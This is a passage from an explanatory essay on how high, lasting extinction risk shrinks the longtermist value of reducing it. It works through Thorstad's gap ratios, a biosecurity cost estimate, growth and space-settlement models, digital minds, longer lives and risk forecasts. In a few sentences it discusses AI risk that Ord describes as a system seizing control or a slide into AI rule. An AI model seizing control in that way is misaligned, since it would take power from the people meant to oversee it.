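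That floor of 2.5 depends on the model's assumption that no unit of time is shorter than a century, one of six assumptions Muñoz Morán lists in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. He replaces centuries with years, lets the risk vary, and multiplies each year's value by the chance of surviving until then. If extinction can come in any year, humanity could be saved and still go extinct later in the same century.

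With a steady yearly risk that adds up to 20% per century, humanity can expect to last another 448 years. Living people, if each has 40 years left, can expect 38 of them, so the ratio between the two is 11.7 instead of 12.5. At 50% per century, the ratio is 4.1 instead of 5. At 90%, humanity can expect 43 years and living people 26, which gives a ratio of 1.7. As the risk rises further, the ratio approaches 1 but stays above it because births continue until extinction.

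### A $250 billion biosecurity programme

Thorstad demonstrates the effect on a well-known 2017 calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie about engineered and accidental pandemics. They imagined a programme that costs $250 billion and removes 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe that ends humanity. They assumed that without such a catastrophe 10 billion people would live on Earth for a million years, or 10¹⁶ life-years in total. They used three methods to estimate the number of catastrophes per century, and the estimates differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

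The cost per life-year saved is then *C*/(*NLR*), where *C* is the $250 billion, *N* is the number of catastrophes per century, *L* is the life-years lost in each, and *R* is the 1% reduction. For example, if one catastrophe is expected every 200 centuries, *N* is 0.005. The programme then prevents 0.00005 catastrophes and saves an expected 500 billion life-years, at a cost of 50 cents each.

Thorstad adds background risk to this estimate, in which a century of life is worth 10¹² life-years. He writes *r* for the total risk per century and *b* for the biological part of it. If the programme cuts biological risk by 1% in every century from now on, it adds 10¹² × 0.01*b*/[*r*(*r* − 0.01*b*)] life-years. If it cuts the risk only in this century, it adds 10¹² × 0.01*b*/*r* life-years, which is the formula *dv*/*r* again.

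| Dollars per life-year saved | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes per century | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | 0.00005 to 0.00014 |
| Original estimate | 0.125 to 0.50 | 31 to 1,600 | 18 to 50 |
| Cut in every century, *r* = 20% | 50 to 200 | 12,500 to 625,000 | 7,100 to 20,000 |
| Cut in every century, *r* = 1% | 0.25 to 0.50 | 31 to 1,600 | 18 to 50 |
| Cut in this century only, *r* = 20% | 250 to 1,000 | 62,500 to 3.1 million | 36,000 to 100,000 |
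| Cut in this century only, *r* = 1% | 25 to 50 | 3,100 to 156,000 | 1,800 to 5,000 |

Apart from rounding, these are Thorstad's figures with two corrections to Method 1. His 2023 working paper, later accepted by the journal *Ethics*, gives an original estimate of up to $5.00. That would fit a frequency of 0.0005, but the paper gives 0.005 and uses it in the later calculations, so the upper figure should be $0.50. The paper also gives a range of $13 to $50 in the last row. The $13 comes from a biological risk of 2%, which is impossible when the total risk is 1%. With biological risk limited to 1%, as a footnote in the paper requires, the range starts at $25.

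Thorstad compares the results with two standards. Many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best global health charities save a life for several thousand dollars, which Thorstad converts to a benchmark of about $100 per life-year. The original estimates are below $100 except in part of Method 2's range. When the programme affects only this century and the risk is 20%, all the estimates are above $100, although Method 1 still looks cheap by government standards. If the risk is 1% instead, only Method 1 is below $100.

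Two steps produce this fall, and they are not equally convincing. Thorstad describes the original calculation as a cut in biological risk across all time. But *N* × *R* is the number of catastrophes prevented in one century, so the formula he quotes better fits a cut in one century. On that reading, the last two rows are the fair comparison, and they differ only in how long humanity can expect to survive. The fourth row is misleading. A 1% risk seems to make no difference there because the programme gets credit for reducing the risk in every later century, which almost exactly cancels the loss from a shorter future.

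Thorstad's last formula gives the original estimates when *r* is 0.01% per century, since 10¹² divided by 0.0001 is 10¹⁶. Ord also estimates the risk from all natural causes over the next hundred years at 0.01%, so a million expected years is a reasonable assumption for a humanity that faces only natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes. Raising the risk from 0.01% to 1% makes each life-year cost a hundred times as much, and raising it to 20% makes each cost two thousand times as much.

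If the 10 billion people in the example have 40 years left on average, they stand to lose 400 billion life-years, and the gap ratio falls from 25,000 in the original calculation to 12.5 at a risk of 20%. Counting living people alone, the programme costs between about $3,100 and $12,500 per life-year under Method 1 and at least $450,000 under the other two methods. With the highest estimates of biological risk, a government could therefore justify the programme without considering future people. With the lower estimates, high background risk removes most of the programme's apparent value for money.

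### Can the risk stay the same?

A constant 20% extinction risk is hard to believe as a literal forecast. Sittler describes two views of where the risk comes from, and whether it could stay constant depends on which view is right.

One possibility is that a few causes, such as great-power war and pandemics, account for most of the extinction risk. If so, humanity's survival for a thousand centuries would be strong evidence that people had dealt with those causes, because otherwise they would probably have died out. The risk, given survival so far, would therefore have to fall over time.

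The other picture comes from Bostrom, who compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Most draws have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If the urn never runs out, each century brings new draws, and surviving earlier draws doesn't protect us from later ones.

Humanity might one day discover every important technology, and the risk from new discoveries would then end. Sittler points out that reaching that point could be very dangerous: with 500 risky technologies still to come and a 1% chance of extinction from each, fewer than one civilisation in a hundred would survive to discover them all. The risk could also rise, for instance if weapons became impossible to defend against. The formula would then overstate the value of the future.

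The short derivation of *V* also assumed that centuries are independent, so that surviving one is no evidence about the next, when it gave the survivors the same prospects as before. But nobody knows the true risk, and survival is evidence about it. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% in every century or 39% in every century, which averages 20%. After one century of survival, the low figure is more likely, and the estimated risk for the next century drops to about 15%. After ten centuries, it is 1.3%. The estimate falls because long survival would be unlikely if the risk were 39%, even though the true risk never changes.

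Treating an average risk of 20% as a known constant undervalues the future, and the more likely it is that the true risk is very low, the larger the error. Thorstad finds a related fault in the biosecurity estimate, which multiplies separate averages for the frequency of catastrophes and the length of the future, even though frequent catastrophes would make the future short.

In a comment on a forum post of Thorstad's paper, Ord agrees that if the risk per period stays high, the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe soon falls from "overwhelming" to "just 'large'" and starts to approach the benefit to people who already exist. His main objection is to the assumption that the risk stays high, which he thinks is more contentious than assuming that humanity will last as long as a typical species, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie did. A reply to his comment called this the heart of the disagreement,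 which the algebra cannot settle.

### Can every century be worth the same?

The assumption that *v* is fixed is the easiest to challenge. Later centuries might have many more people, or people with much better lives. Either change would raise the longtermist value at every level of risk.

Future centuries might also hold fewer people. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who assume that the world's birth rate settles at 1.66 children per woman. The population then shrinks for centuries, and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. If each lives 80 years, they add 1.6 to 2.4 trillion life-years to the 320 billion that living people have left. The gap ratio is then between 6 and 8.5, lower than under a constant extinction risk of 20%.

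Assuming a fixed birth rate for centuries is as bold as assuming a fixed extinction risk. Thorstad gives reasons to doubt the usual predictions of a recovery, such as falling birth rates in even the most fertile groups, but he also urges caution about demographic forecasts over such long periods. Still, the projection makes the model's constant population look less pessimistic, because a steady 8 billion people is more than some demographers expect.

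### What Thorstad concludes

Thorstad's central claim is that when extinction risk is high, preventing extinction can have astronomical value only if the risk soon falls. People who want to show that preventing extinction is important usually argue that the danger is great, and their critics usually reply that it is small. If the danger is lasting, he says, each side's argument supports the other's conclusion. Ord replied that he had made broadly the same point in *The Precipice*.

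*High risk, low reward* considers what this would mean for longtermism. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill define its strong form as the view that, in the most important decisions today, every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. Preventing extinction is one of their main examples. At a constant risk of 20% per century, nearly nine-tenths of the benefit of surviving this century arrives within a thousand years, so the example gives little support to a view about millions of years.

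Critics of longtermism can use the same reasoning to discount the future without saying that later people matter less. An extinction risk of 20% per century hardly affected Jones's results, but it reduces the expected value of a benefit a thousand years away by 89%, because there may be nobody left to receive it.

Thorstad shows how ordinary the values can become with an action that removes one trillionth of this century's risk. Under the model, this is worth a trillionth of a century-value, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. The comparison is fair, because with *v* at 800 billion life-years the action saves less than ten months of one person's life. But he chose a very small cut, and removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth 80 billion life-years. At the charities' price of $100 per life-year, that would justify spending $8 trillion.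 If the risk is 20%, the share that goes to living people would justify $640 billion by itself. The model caps the value of reducing risk at one century-value, which here is 800 billion life-years.

Thorstad still allows that reducing extinction risk could be "quite valuable" at present levels of spending, and he sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on reducing it. Some projects may cost so little for what they achieve that their benefits to people alive today alone justify them, and he says that his arguments do little to challenge such projects. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would be one of them if it works as well as they assume.

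## Do growth, lasting protection or longer lives change the result?

If extinction risk stays at 20% per century, averting extinction now is worth 12.5 times as much to everyone who will ever live as to the people alive today. That ratio also depends on three simplifying assumptions: every century is worth the same, a programme lowers the risk in only one century, and people alive today have 40 years left. The gap widens, sometimes enormously, if later centuries are worth more or the protection lasts longer, but it can almost close if people alive today live much longer.

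### If later centuries are worth more

To allow for larger populations or better lives, *High risk, low reward* replaces the fixed value per century with three patterns of growth. If the present century is the first, the tenth is worth 10*v* under linear growth, 100*v* under quadratic growth and 1,000*v* under cubic growth.

The sum works as before, except that each century now has its own weight. Under linear growth the future is worth

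*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + 2*v*(1 − *r*)² + 3*v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*².

A programme that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r* + *fr*. This raises every term in the sum by the same proportion, so the programme adds *V* × *fr*/(1 − *r*). For linear growth, this equals *fv*/*r*. The same step gives the other formulas in the table.

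Thorstad applies them to a programme that removes a tenth of this century's risk. If the risk is 20%, the programme removes two percentage points, which is worth 0.008*v* to living people (0.02 × 0.4*v*). If the risk is 2%, the programme is worth 0.0008*v*. Dividing his values by these amounts gives the gap ratios.

| Growth in value | Value of a relative cut *f* | 10% cut, *r* = 20% | Gap ratio | 10% cut, *r* = 2% | Gap ratio |
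|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *fv* | 0.1*v* | 12.5 | 0.1*v* | 125 |
| Linear | *fv*/*r* | 0.5*v* | 63 | 5*v* | 6,250 |
| Quadratic | *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*² | 4.5*v* | 560 | 495*v* | 620,000 |
| Cubic | *fv*(*r*² − 6*r* + 6)/*r*³ | 60.5*v* | 7,600 | 73,505*v* | 92 million |

Thorstad asks whether the value is astronomical, and he points out that even quadratic growth gives less than five times the value of the present century when the risk is 20%. That fairly answers his question, but 4.5*v* is still 560 times what living people gain. A project could therefore fail a cost-benefit test by a factor of 500 when only living people count and pass it when future people count too.

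Growth also means that reducing extinction risk is worth less when the background risk is higher. Without growth, cutting the risk by a given proportion is worth the same at every level of risk. With linear growth, the same proportional cut is worth a tenth as much at 20% risk as at 2%, and with cubic growth it is worth less than a thousandth as much.

The cubic figure depends heavily on when growth starts. At a risk of 20% per century, the thirteenth century from now contributes the most to the total. It would be worth 2,197*v*, and humanity has a 5.5% chance of surviving to the end of it. If every century stayed at *v* for a thousand years and cubic growth began only then, the gap ratio would fall from 7,600 to about 820.

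Exponential growth can make the sum infinite. At a risk of 20% per century, this happens if value grows by at least 25% per century, which is only about 0.22% a year. At 20% growth per century, the sum is finite and the 10% cut is worth 0.6*v*, for a gap ratio of about 75. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Wellbeing also doesn't keep pace with income. Elon Musk is over a million times richer than Thorstad, but Thorstad doubts that Musk is a million times better off.

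### Settling the stars

A civilisation that spread through space in every direction at a steady speed would grow cubically, because its volume would increase with the cube of time. Thorstad takes this case from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, whose model compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would buy 10,000 years of healthy life. The long-term option would raise the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years by some small amount *p*.

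Tarsney deliberately sets *p* very low. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for the whole thousand years, it could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

After the thousand years, the survivors set out for other stars at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star they reach supports 300 million people, and Earth continues to support 6 billion. Every year there is also a small probability *h* that something cancels the benefit of having survived. Usually this would be extinction, but another civilisation might also have arisen in humanity's place. If *n*(*t*) is the number of stars settled by year *t*, the long-term option is worth

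*p* × ∫ (6 billion + 300 million × *n*(*t*)) × e^(−*ht*) d*t*

in life-years. It beats the public health programmes if *h* is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% per century. At 20% per century it loses badly: the million dollars buys about ten weeks of life in the period after the first thousand years. If humanity never leaves Earth, the long-term option wins only if the risk is below roughly one in a million per century.

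Thorstad objects that the model has settlers moving on from each planet immediately, although filling a planet with people would take time. Slower expansion lowers the threshold. The number of stars within reach at time *t* is proportional to speed³*t*³, and the integral of *t*³e^(−*ht*) is 6/*h*⁴, so the value of settlement is proportional to speed³/*h*⁴. A tenfold cut in speed therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of 5.6, which is 10^(3/4). At one hundredth of the speed of light, the long-term option wins only if the risk is below 0.24% per century, and at one thousandth, only if it is below 0.04%.

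Delaying settlement matters less when the risk is near the threshold. A further 500-year delay lowers the threshold only from 0.000135 to 0.000133, since a civilisation with so little risk can expect to last for thousands of years. But at a risk of 20% per century, the same delay would remove two-thirds of the value of settlement.

The threshold also depends on the price of safety. Shulman and Thornley's figure of $400 billion for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in catastrophic risk equals a reduction of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per million dollars, or 125,000 times Tarsney's *p*. If the same price held for extinction, the threshold would rise from 1.3% to about 16% per century, even allowing for the chance that humanity dies out within the first thousand years. Tarsney also leaves out the benefits during those thousand years, which make up nearly nine-tenths of total benefits if the population is steady and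 the risk is 20% per century. His model is therefore a severe test of spending on the far future, and failing it at a 20% risk is weak evidence against AI safety.

### A shrinking population

The population can grow only if people have enough children. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) projects only 20 to 30 billion further births, and the total is similar for any fertility rate from 1.0 to 1.8 children per woman. At 1.66, the US rate in 2020, births worldwide would fall from about 140 million a year in 2022 to 20 million a year by 2350.

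High extinction risk takes away less from a future that is already short. If births fall steadily by 0.6% a year, the pace needed to reach 20 million in 2350, about 24 billion more people would be born without extinction. A risk of 20% per century lowers the expected number to 17 billion and gives a gap ratio of about 5, compared with 11.7 for a steady population with the same year-by-year risk.

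Geruso and Spears cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance of fertility staying below replacement until 2300, and they find no case in which a low-fertility population returned to a lasting rate high enough to stop its decline. But they offer the rate of 1.66 as an illustration, not a prediction, and admit there is "something silly" about extending the decline forever. They worry mainly that a much smaller humanity would be easier to wipe out, which would make extinction risk rise as the population fell.

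These projections are a good reason not to take growth for granted. But they don't bring the expected gap ratio down to 5, because even a small chance of growth can account for most of the average. If quadratic growth had a 10% chance and decline a 90% chance, the expected ratio would be about 60.

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, study the related question of whether the population would recover after a catastrophe that left survivors. It would if natural resources limited its size, because each survivor would have more land and income and would raise more children. But if social norms determined family size, a war that killed half of humanity would leave every later generation half as large as it would otherwise have been. In a standard economic model of fertility, the losses would also last, because higher wages make time spent on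 children more expensive.

If the population does not recover, the longtermist valuation no longer favours preventing extinction over saving lives in general. Alexandrie and Eden consider a combined intervention that costs about $45,000 per life saved. About $5,000 pays for bed nets against malaria, and $40,000 gives the person saved an average share of the world's capital, so that wages and birth rates stay the same. In their model, this makes every later generation larger by one part in 8 billion. At an extinction risk of 20%, that is worth an expected 500 life-years (5*v* divided by 8 billion), or 12.5 times the 40 years the person gains, which is the same gap ratio as for preventing extinction. They warn against relying on the estimate, which assumes that today's fertility pattern continues indefinitely.

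### Digital populations

Advanced AI could break that pattern. Alexandrie and Eden suggest that machine labour and capital might grow rapidly until energy or land limited them, and that people might one day reproduce by uploading their minds to computers. A population of digital minds could grow by copying, so we could infer little about its size from birth rates among biological humans.

Population growth could change the result even without spreading through space. Suppose digital minds made the population a thousand times larger from next century onwards, with each mind counting as much as a person and the risk still at 20% per century. Surviving this century would be worth 4,001*v* (one century at today's size, plus an expected four at a thousand times that size), and the gap ratio would be about 10,000. In Tarsney's more ambitious case, computers around each star support 10²⁵ happy lives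 at a time. His long-term option then beats public health by a factor of more than ten billion, even with a 20% risk per century and his tiny *p*.

High risk shortens the future, but a large enough population can make up for that within a few centuries, so the gap may still be wide. Nobody knows whether digital minds would have experiences that matter morally, or whether anyone would create them in such numbers. Even a very small chance of such a population would dominate the average, and how far tiny probabilities should guide decisions is disputed.

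### Protection that lasts

Suppose, as in one version of the biosecurity estimate, that a programme lowers the risk by a fraction *f* in every century from now on. The gain is the difference between two values of the future, one at the lower risk and one at the original risk:

*v*(1 − (1 − *f*)*r*)/((1 − *f*)*r*) − *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *fv*/((1 − *f*)*r*).

A permanent 10% cut lowers a risk of 20% per century to 18%. This raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 4.556*v*, a gain of 0.556*v*, which is more than five times the gain from the same cut lasting one century. Living people still gain only 0.008*v*, because they will die before the later reductions take effect, so the gap ratio rises to 69.

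Larger permanent cuts in risk are worth disproportionately more. A 90% cut in every century is worth 45*v*, with a gap ratio of 625, and removing all risk forever would have infinite value. Thorstad says he knows of no proposal that could do that. Removing all risk for a limited number of centuries adds only one *v* per century.

Could anything done today lower the risk in every later century? Thorstad grants that new international institutions might reduce it for several centuries, but he doubts that they or their successors would still be doing so in millions of years. At 20% per century they wouldn't have to. If the 10% cut lasted for *N* centuries and then lapsed, it would still deliver a share 1 − 0.82ᴺ of the permanent value:

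| How long the 10% cut lasts | Value | Share of the permanent value |
|---|---|---|
| One century | 0.10*v* | 18% |
| Five centuries | 0.35*v* | 63% |
| Ten centuries | 0.48*v* | 86% |
| Forever | 0.56*v* | 100% |

Knowledge might last longer than institutions. Suppose AI accounted for two of the 20 percentage points of extinction risk in every century, and researchers found a method that kept all later systems under control. The method would cut each century's risk by 10% for as long as people kept using it. But it would have to work on systems very different from today's, and every developer capable of causing a catastrophe would have to adopt it.

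The programme also deserves credit only for how much sooner it provides the protection. If other researchers would have found the same method a century later, the programme is worth 0.1*v*, the same as a cut in this century alone. The case for lasting protection therefore requires an opportunity that later generations would not have, such as, perhaps, a treaty that is possible only before an arms race begins. For most safety research, a head start of a few decades seems more realistic than one of ten centuries.

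### If living people could expect 1,400 years

Growth and lasting protection both add to the value for future people, while longer lives would add to what living people have to lose. In a paper on when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom supposes that advanced AI could cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, so at that rate the average person would live about another 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

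At 20% per century, the yearly extinction risk *h* is 0.00223, and humanity can expect to last 1/*h*, or 448 years. Living people would face two dangers, extinction and their own yearly risk of death *m*, which is 1/1,400 or 0.00071. They could expect to live for

1/(*m* + *h*) = 1/(0.00071 + 0.00223) = 340 years.

If the population stays at 8 billion, the longtermist value of averting extinction now is 8 billion times 448 years, of which living people would receive 8 billion times 340. The gap ratio, 1 + *m*/*h*, is therefore 448/340, or about 1.3.

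| Extinction risk per century | Humanity's expected survival | Living people's expected years | Gap ratio | Gap ratio with 40 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 144 years | 131 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 448 years | 340 | 1.3 | 11.7 |
| 1% | 9,950 years | 1,227 | 8.1 | 249 |
| 0.1% | 99,950 years | 1,381 | 72 | 2,500 |

The gap closes because the value to people alive today rises. The government programme that lowers AI risk by 0.1 percentage points would save them an expected 2.7 billion life-years, about nine times as many as before. Its longtermist value would stay the same, since the population would still be 8 billion for just as long, but would consist mostly of the same people throughout.

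This result assumes that everyone alive today gets the treatment immediately. Bostrom puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, so about 1.2 billion of today's people would die during a twenty-year wait. The ratio would then be about 1.5. If only half of living people ever received the treatment, the ratio would be about 2.4, which is still far below 11.7.

The assumption of a constant population matters much more. If people lived for 1,400 years, keeping the population at 8 billion would allow fewer than 6 million births a year. If births continued at the 2022 rate of 140 million and the newborns lived just as long, the population would pass 60 billion within five centuries. The gap ratio would be 8.8. Longer lives bring the two valuations together only if people also have very few children and nobody creates digital minds in large numbers.

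It may also be inconsistent to assume that AI cures ageing but leaves extinction risk at 20% per century. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence under human control could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. If that cut the risk to 1% per century, humanity could expect to last almost 10,000 years, and even people who lived for 1,400 years would see only about an eighth of that time.

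## How far and how soon must risk fall for the future to dominate again?

If extinction risk fell to 1% per century, living people with 40 years left would see little of the future that a programme protects. The gap ratio would be 250, compared with 12.5 if risk stayed at 20% per century. Many people who worry about AI expect such a fall because they think humanity has to get through the transition to advanced AI only once. But the ratio depends on all the extinction risks that remain after the transition, including those unrelated to AI.

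### Estimates for this century

Ord's one in six comes from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, which also has the best-known estimates by cause. Two years later, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 "superforecasters", who had good records on short-range questions, and 89 experts to estimate the probability of extinction by 2100. The participants worked in teams and could earn money for persuasive arguments and for predicting one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a median forecast for all causes combined of 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Hadshar lists the tournament's forecasts for separate causes alongside Ord's.

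| Cause | Ord, next 100 years | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Experts, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | – |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 3.3% | – | – |
| Other human-made risks | 2% | – | – |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | – | – |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | – |
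| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% | – |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 6% |

Ord's "other" risks include nanotechnology and lasting dystopias. If the risks are independent, his separate figures combine to about 18%. This is slightly more than his total because the figures are all rounded.

Ord's column covers existential catastrophes of every kind, whereas the tournament's covers only outcomes that leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. That explains part of the difference between the estimates, but it can hardly explain why Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is 330 times the superforecasters' figure.

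It is hard to say whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. The wording of a question can also greatly affect the answers. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages did. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about such probabilities.

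The newest forecasts concern a less extreme outcome than extinction. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives AI a 10% chance of causing one by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and a 2% chance if it progresses slowly. With rapid progress, the median forecast for such a catastrophe from any cause is 15%. These numbers can't be used directly as extinction probabilities, since most people might survive. In the tournament, AI experts thought extinction from AI a quarter as likely as a catastrophe of this size, and superforecasters thought it about a sixth as likely. Like Ord, the 2026 panel leaves a large part of the risk to causes other than AI. Its median expert attributes about two-thirds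 of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario, and Ord's figures imply 60%.

All these estimates stop at or soon after 2100, but the gap ratio depends mainly on the risk in later centuries. Forecasts for those centuries are rare. After the tournament, some participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200, assuming that artificial general intelligence (cheap AI that can fully replace human labour) arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' medians were 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, which imply a risk of about 2% in the twenty-second century and are consistent with risk rising after AI arrives. The experts' medians were 6% and 7%, which imply a risk of about 1.1% in the twenty-second century and are consistent with risk falling.

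If risk then stayed at the same level indefinitely, the gap ratio would be about 120 using the superforecasters' figures and 235 using the experts'. But only 23 experts answered, and subtracting one median from another is a crude way to estimate what a typical person believes. When the question instead assumed that AI had driven world economic growth to 15% in a year, the experts gave 3% and 5%, and most of the apparent fall in risk disappeared.

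### Surviving AI is not enough

On Ord's figures, the answer depends heavily on which dangers recur. Suppose the AI transition happens this century. (Most experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expect artificial general intelligence before 2100, with a median date of 2050.) The gap ratio for a cut in this century's risk is 2.5 divided by the risk in each later century.

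If every danger recurs, including AI, the later risk is one in six per century and the ratio is 15.

If humanity faces the AI risk only once and the other dangers persist, we need to take AI out of the total. Humanity has a five-in-six chance of surviving everything and a nine-in-ten chance of surviving AI. If the risks are independent, its chance of surviving the others is 5/6 divided by 9/10, or 92.6%. That leaves a risk of 7.4% per century and a ratio of about 34. (Combining Ord's separate figures for the other dangers gives 8.7% and a ratio of 29.)

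If total risk falls to 0.01% per century, Ord's estimate for natural causes alone, the ratio is 25,000. Reaching that level would require eliminating almost all human-caused risk.

The table applies these cases to the programme that cuts AI risk from 10% to 9.9% and adds a case where only the smaller dangers on Ord's list remain. The programme is worth 0.0004*v* to living people in every row.

| Dangers that remain after this century | Risk per century | Programme's value to everyone | Gap ratio |
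|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 16.7% | 0.006*v* | 15 |
| All except AI | 7.4% | 0.0135*v* | 34 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, environmental damage and natural causes | 0.32% | 0.31*v* | 780 |
| Natural causes other than pandemics | 0.01% | 10*v* | 25,000 |

AI is by far the largest danger on the list, yet removing it from every later century only slightly more than doubles the ratio. Removing a share *s* of later risk multiplies the ratio by 1/(1 − *s*), so removing 60% of the risk multiplies it by 2.5 at most, and a hundredfold increase requires removing 99%. Even a risk much smaller than AI's can therefore limit the ratio. A nuclear risk of one in a thousand per century would keep it at or below 2,500, however safe everything else became.

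The same is true of the tournament's forecasts, if we treat them as risks per century. Removing AI risk from later centuries raises the ratio from 250 to about 400 using the superforecasters' figures, and from 42 to 81 using the experts' figures. The superforecasters' ratio starts higher because they think extinction is less likely.

So a safe transition restores the very large ratios only if the other dangers also shrink, perhaps with the help of AI. According to the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the time of perils hypothesis needs a separate premise that AI that does what people want can also solve the risks unrelated to AI.

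The AI risk may also combine several different risks. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, points out that Ord does not say exactly what his 10% covers. He focuses on a system that seizes control, but also mentions a slow slide into a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. Misuse could happen in any century, while a system can take control only once. If half of the 10% recurs, the later risk is 12% per century and the ratio drops from 34 to 21.

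Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Applying that margin to the 7.4% risk from other dangers gives ratios from 11 to about 100. The post's author finds even this margin surprisingly narrow and thinks estimates of existential risk may be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The uncertainty about risk in the present century carries over to later centuries, about which nobody has much evidence.

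### If the danger lasts for several centuries

In the cases so far, the danger ends with this century. *High risk, low reward* allows it to last longer. In its version of the time of perils, the risk is *r* per century for *N* centuries, starting with this one, and then falls permanently to a post-peril risk, *q*.

A humanity that gets through the perils faces a constant risk of *q*, so its future is worth *S* = *v*(1 − *q*)/*q* by the constant-risk formula. It has a chance of (1 − *r*)ᴺ of getting that far. Adding the value of the perilous centuries themselves gives the value of the future as it looks today:

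*V* = *v*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ](1 − *r*)/*r* + (1 − *r*)ᴺ*S*.

As in the growth models, a programme that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *V* × *fr*/(1 − *r*). Substituting for *V* gives Thorstad's formula:

value of the cut = *fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*.

The first term is the gain during the perilous centuries. It is never more than *fv*, the value the cut would have if the danger lasted forever. The second, which Thorstad calls the "crucial factor", is the gain from reaching safety. It equals the extra chance of surviving this century, *fr*, times the chance of surviving the remaining *N* − 1 perilous centuries, times the value of the safe future, *S*.

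With two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, cutting a 20% risk by 10% is worth about 16*v*. The first part of the formula comes to 0.1 × 0.36*v*, or 0.036*v*. The safe future is worth 999*v*, so the second part comes to 0.02 × 0.8 × 999*v*, or about 16*v*. Living people gain 0.008*v* from the same cut, so the gap ratio is about 2,000. Thorstad's table gives the value of this cut in other cases. The gap ratios in brackets, which are not his, are the unrounded values divided by 0.008*v*.

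| Post-peril risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* (200) | 0.9*v* (110) | 0.4*v* (44) | 0.1*v* (16) | 0.1*v* (12.5) |
| 0.1% | 16*v* (2,000) | 8.3*v* (1,000) | 2.8*v* (350) | 0.4*v* (48) | 0.1*v* (12.5) |
| 0.01% | 160*v* (20,000) | 82*v* (10,000) | 26.9*v* (3,400) | 3*v* (370) | 0.1*v* (13) |

The future can therefore fail to dominate either because risk stays too high after the perilous period or because that period lasts too long. In the top row, a post-peril risk of 1% keeps the value of the cut below two century-values, even if the peril lasts only two centuries. In the right-hand column, humanity has only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty centuries at 20% risk, so lowering the post-peril risk a hundredfold makes almost no difference.

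Thorstad illustrates the point with two people. One has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and will probably live a long and happy life if she survives it. The other faces the same daily chance for a year. It makes sense for the first to try hard to survive, since she has a 64% chance of reaching Monday. The second has less than one chance in 10³⁵ of surviving the year, so he would do better to make his remaining days as happy as he can. Thorstad thinks a long time of perils would put humanity in a position closer to the second person's.

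How far risk must fall depends on how long the perils last and how high the risk is during them. At 20% per century, each further century of danger removes a fifth of the remaining value of reaching safety. Ten more perilous centuries reduce that value about as much as a tenfold increase in post-peril risk would. With a post-peril risk of 0.01%, the gap ratio stays above 1,000 if the perils last at most fifteen centuries.

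Delay does much less harm when the risk in the meantime is lower. If the perilous risk is 1% per century and lasts for ten centuries before falling to 0.01%, the ratio is still about 23,000, compared with 3,400 when the perilous risk is 20%. Ord's figures give a ratio of about 12,000 if humanity survives the AI transition this century, faces a 7.4% risk per century from other dangers for ten more centuries, and only then reaches 0.01%. Humanity would have a 46% chance of surviving those ten centuries. On these figures, the other dangers have to shrink eventually, but they can do so well after the danger from AI does.

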